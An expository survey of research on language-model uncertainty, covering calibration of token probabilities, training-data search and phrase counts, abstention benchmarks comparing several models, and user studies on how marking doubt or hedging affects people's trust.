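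Token probabilities can be far too high. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and a model tries to pick it from 24 candidates. GPT-4.1 gave its chosen pieces an average probability of 97%, but only 53% of its 554 choices were right. Rescaling the probabilities to average 53% fixed the overconfidence but did not make them better at separating right choices from wrong ones (the AUROC was 0.64 before and 0.62 after).

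Token probabilities also depend on wording, since a model can express one fact in many ways. A system can avoid this problem by asking the same question several times, grouping the answers by meaning, and computing the entropy of the groups. The three birthdays give an entropy of log 3, or 1.10, the highest possible for three attempts. Three identical answers give zero, even if all three are wrong. Ensembles of classifiers have the same weakness, since their members can also agree on a wrong answer.

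A system can also ask the model how confident it is. In a separate request, Poelitz and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to divide 100% of its belief among the 24 pieces. The resulting percentages were better calibrated than the raw probabilities, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 15 percentage points instead of 44. However, they were no better at separating right from wrong choices, with an AUROC of 0.65.

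The stated beliefs of GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 became more spread out when the researchers made the instructions vaguer. Their spread hardly changed when the researchers added pieces that looked like the right one, although errors rose sharply. The models often moved most of their belief to a single wrong piece and were almost as confident as before, much as a classifier mistakes a dog for a cat. They usually did not divide their belief among the look-alikes.

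Other researchers look inside the network for signs that it has learned a name or fact. Such signs might relate more closely to the training data, but a signal that controls whether a model declines to answer does not necessarily indicate missing knowledge. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) tests a direction in a network's internal activity, derived from question-answering tests. Strengthening it raised abstention on subjective, ambiguous and fast-changing questions from at most 44% to between 88% and 98%. Abstention on small talk also rose, from between 8% and 14% to between 64% and 90%. A Llama model that had answered "Hey man, what's up?" normally now replied that there was no earlier conversation. The direction seems to control withholding an answer in general.

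### Searching the training text

When the training text is public, a system can search it directly, as OLMoTrace does for OLMo models. It finds the longest passages of an answer that appear word for word in the training data, keeps the ones with the rarest words, and shows up to ten documents for each. A search takes about 4.5 seconds. If the model writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the user can open a training document with the same words and check its source.

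Showing people the matching documents resembles showing a doctor the nearest training cases, but Liu and colleagues warn that the documents are neither causes of the answer nor evidence for it. A false statement can appear word for word on hundreds of websites. A search for exact wording can also miss familiar content when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code after renaming the variables. Each changed name broke up the matching passage, and for longer pieces of code the true source no longer came first in the results.

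Counting phrases is a simpler method. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) counted how often short phrases from questions and answers occurred in the 1.3 trillion tokens used to train the RedPajama models. One question, about who wrote the Communist Manifesto, included its publication date. The phrase "for the Communist" appeared about 56,000 times and "21, 1848" about 4,600 times, so the counts vary widely within a single question on a famous subject.

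These counts predicted errors only weakly, with an AUROC of about 0.6 when the model had to answer from memory. Questions with common phrases were somewhat more likely to get right answers. The researchers then trained small classifiers to spot wrong answers in sets where half the answers were wrong. Adding the counts to the token probabilities raised the best accuracy from 77.6% to 78.1% on one set of questions, from 71.2% to 72.8% on another, and from 64% to 73% on a third. The last gain is uncertain because accuracy without the counts varied by about 13 points between runs.

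Counting names works better than counting phrases, at least for deciding when to look something up. *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that makes two checks. Before the model answers, the system counts how often the names in the question occur in the training text, and searches Wikipedia if the average is below 1,000. After each sentence of the answer, it picks out the pairs of names that the sentence connects. If a pair never occurs together within 1,000 tokens of training text, the system searches again and has the model rewrite the sentence. In one example, the model confidently named the wrong director of a film, and the film and that director never appeared together in the training text.

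The second check detects new combinations of familiar things, like the tropical disease in a polar region. A correct statement can still have a count of zero if the text says "NYC" where the answer says "New York City", and a false one can have a positive count because a film and a director can appear together for other reasons.

On questions that require combining several facts, a small OLMo-2 model gave the exact right answer 20.1% of the time without looking anything up and 32.7% with both checks. The best rival method, which relied on the model's internal states, reached 25.3%. Min and colleagues' method also used different search queries from its rivals, so the whole gain can't be credited to the counts. In a cleaner comparison, searching once for every question gave 23.7%, while searching only when the names were rare gave 27.6%.

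When the names occurred ten times or fewer, two methods based on internal signals such as token probabilities did barely better than no search. Min and colleagues suggest that the model has too little information about rare names to detect its own uncertainty. This is a problem for any method that uses a model's confidence to detect unfamiliar questions.

The researchers also applied the OLMo-2 counts to models with undisclosed training data. The share of exactly right answers rose to 59.7% for GPT-5-chat, compared with 51.0% for the best rival method. They attribute this to the large overlap between collections of web text. A public collection may be a useful stand-in for common knowledge, but it doesn't show what a company has added from private sources. The system uses the counts to trigger a search rather than to warn a person, and Min and colleagues only suggest that models could also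 decline to answer based on them.

### Do models abstain when they should?

Tests of abstention cover much more than gaps in the training data. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes AbstentionBench, a 2025 collection with six kinds of unanswerable question. Five of these are questions that leave out necessary information, have no known answer, rest on a false premise, ask for an opinion, or can be read in several ways. The sixth asks about facts that have changed since training, and is the only one that directly concerns the age of the training data.

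*DeclineCraft* (2026) tests such gaps more directly, with questions based on web pages published after the models' training ended. The table shows how often four versions of Google's Gemini correctly declined to answer, first from memory and then after one search of a document collection that did not contain the answer.

| Model | Declined from memory | Declined after one search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 77.7% |
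| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.0% | 87.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with extra reasoning | 6.7% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.7% | 71.3% |

Without a search, Gemini 3 Flash tried to answer nearly everything, with an abstention rate of 3.7%. It was also the best of the four models on answerable questions, so more knowledge did not lead to more abstention. GPT-OSS 120B, an older OpenAI model, answered about a fifth of the "unanswerable" questions correctly from memory, so some of them were answerable, but far too few to explain Gemini's low abstention rate.

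The improvement after a search makes sense, because the model can then check whether the retrieved documents contain the answer. *SAGE-QA* (2026) tested this on 10,000 questions about short passages. When the passage lacked the answer, Claude still gave one 8.5% of the time and Gemini 11.3%. Open-weight models, including Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, did so between 29% and 51% of the time before further training on the task.

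Newer models are much better at recalling facts. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer, and leaves the score unchanged when a model declines to answer. When the test first appeared, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored slightly above zero on a scale from −100 to 100. Claude Fable 5.2 now scores 67 at its highest setting, on a version with the easiest questions removed.

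Most of this score comes from knowledge. Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, so a score of 67 implies that it gets about 12% wrong and declines or only partly answers the other 9%. When it doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time. Two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, do so in only 4% of such cases. The next-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, apparently a very small model, so a low rate alone doesn't show that a model is a useful adviser.

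*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models decline to answer at the right time, separately from their general tendency to decline. The researchers wrote 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic research papers and gave eight models two versions of each. One version included the right answer, and the other replaced it with another wrong one. Both let the model abstain. The last column is an estimate calculated from the published totals.

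| Model | Abstained, right answer listed | Abstained, right answer removed | Right when it answered, right answer listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | 68% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | 60% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 58% |
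| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | 52% |

Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 points on average, and the increase was statistically reliable only for Astra and Fable 5.1. When the right answer is listed, Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention as a mistake. This is harsh, because a model that hasn't learned a finding should abstain. Astra answered only 37% of those questions, but about 92% of the answers it gave were right, which is a good tradeoff if wrong answers do much more harm than abstentions.

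In the other version of the questions, the researchers removed the right option, and Astra still chose a wrong one in 26% of cases. A model that could recall the findings should have rejected the remaining options, so some of Astra's right answers probably came from picking the most plausible option on the list. No expert checked the questions, and the researchers did not establish whether the models had seen the papers in training, so the test can't show whether they abstain on topics missing from their training data.

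### Marking doubt by word, by reasoning step or for the whole answer

A system can attach one confidence score to a classifier's single answer, but a language model may write several paragraphs in which some statements are much more doubtful than others. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested where to mark the doubt. They recruited 192 Americans who had university degrees and did not work in medicine, and asked each person eight hard medical questions, each with two possible answers. Everyone saw the same answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong, and could follow links or search the web.

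The researchers divided participants into four groups of 48. One group saw no information about uncertainty, and another saw a bar with a single score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The fourth saw the text with doubtful words shaded red.

| Doubt marked for | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Final answers right |
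|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Each argument | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

Marking each word raised people's overall agreement with the answers from 67.4% to 73.0% (odds ratio 1.62). Agreement rose by about the same amount for right and wrong answers, so people became more trusting but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. None of the displays reliably changed the share of final answers that were right.

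The argument diagram did not raise agreement, but people who saw it checked outside sources less. They clicked on links for 31.8% of the questions, compared with 55.7% in the group that saw no uncertainty (odds ratio 0.42). They searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. The published odds ratio for searches is 0.81, although the two search rates suggest a larger drop.

People with the diagram may have skipped searches mainly when it was safe to do so, which would make the drop in searches less worrying. They searched for 33.9% of the questions the AI got wrong and 15.7% of those it got right. The first figure is about the same as the overall rate in the group without any marking. Villavicencio and colleagues think people used the diagram in place of outside checks, which would be risky if its scores were wrong.

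The experiment can't show that the level of detail caused these differences. The word display used token probabilities, while the other two used the model's stated confidence. A diagram of arguments also gives people more to think about than a red bar. The researchers deliberately left the model's uncertainty estimates uncorrected, including overconfident ones, so better estimates might have had different effects.

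### Hedged messages that feel less smooth

Poelitz and colleagues tested whether people benefit when a model expresses doubt in words. They showed recorded conversations from the puzzle task to 210 people in Britain. Participants took the role of the person giving instructions, who could see the target pattern but not the available pieces. They judged whether GPT-4.1 had placed the right piece, and chose whether to accept the move or intervene. The model had placed the right piece only about 36% of the time.

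Each participant saw one of five versions. The first used the original messages, which often just repeated the instruction. The second added a precise description of the chosen piece, and the third also added a hedge to about half of the wrong moves. The researchers used the right answers to decide where to put these hedges. In the fourth version, they put the hedges wherever the model's stated beliefs were widely spread. The fifth kept the original messages but showed participants the board.

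| Version | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Smoothness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 4.08 |
| Description | 78.6% | 57.1% | 3.38 |
| Description, hedges placed using the right answers | 73.7% | 36.4% | 3.29 |
| Description, hedges placed using the model's beliefs | 60.1% | 50.2% | 3.33 |
| Original message, board visible | 64.8% | 30.1% | 3.00 |

With the original messages, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. The description lowered acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points, and well-placed hedges lowered it by another 21. People who saw these hedges did about as well as those who saw the board. They rated the interaction as less smooth than people who saw the original messages did, but nearly all of that drop appeared with the description alone, probably because people noticed more of the mistakes.

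No working system could place hedges this way, because it would need to know the right answers. Hedges based on the model's own beliefs did not reliably improve on the description alone. About 69% of them were on wrong moves, but 64% of all moves were wrong, so their placement was barely better than random. People's acceptance of right moves dropped from 87% to 49% when the moves had such a hedge. Acceptance rose slightly, from 56% to 62%, for wrong moves without one, perhaps because people took the lack of a hedge as reassurance.

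The value of hedging also depends on how often the model is wrong. If people respond as they did here and 36% of moves are right, they make the right choice 42% of the time with the original message, 56% with the description and 67% with well-placed hedges. If 90% of moves are right, those figures become 73%, 75% and 73%, and people would make the right choice only 59% of the time with hedges based on the model's beliefs. Participants judged recorded conversations, so their choices had no effect on what happened next.

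### Which parts of the approach carry over

The rules for declining to answer apply to language models with little change. Token probabilities or the agreement among repeated answers can replace a classifier's confidence score, but the cut-off still works only for questions similar to those used to set it.

Methods for checking whether a case is unlike the training data mostly don't work for language models. With a closed model, nobody outside the company can measure how far a question is from the training data. With an open model, the available searches detect unusual names and wording better than unusual problems. They could miss a patient with a new combination of common symptoms, because the description might contain no rare names.

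A more practical option is to compare the question with documents that the user can inspect, instead of with the training data. A hospital could have the model answer only from its treatment guidelines and decline when no passage covers the question. Results from *DeclineCraft* and *SAGE-QA* suggest that current models do this fairly well, and a doctor could read the passages herself. This approach shows whether the guidelines cover the case, but not whether the model can reason well about it. As in chemistry, developers could also state which topics and dates a model is suitable for.

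Language models have one advantage in tracing doubt to its source because they can ask for missing information. A question such as "Which of the two pink spirals do you mean?" identifies the source of the doubt and helps to remove it. But in the puzzle task with images, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on only 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. GPT-5 asked about twice as often on turns where the recorded player had chosen the wrong piece (22% against 11%), so its questions were at least partly well targeted. When the researchers replaced the images with text, this difference was no longer reliable.
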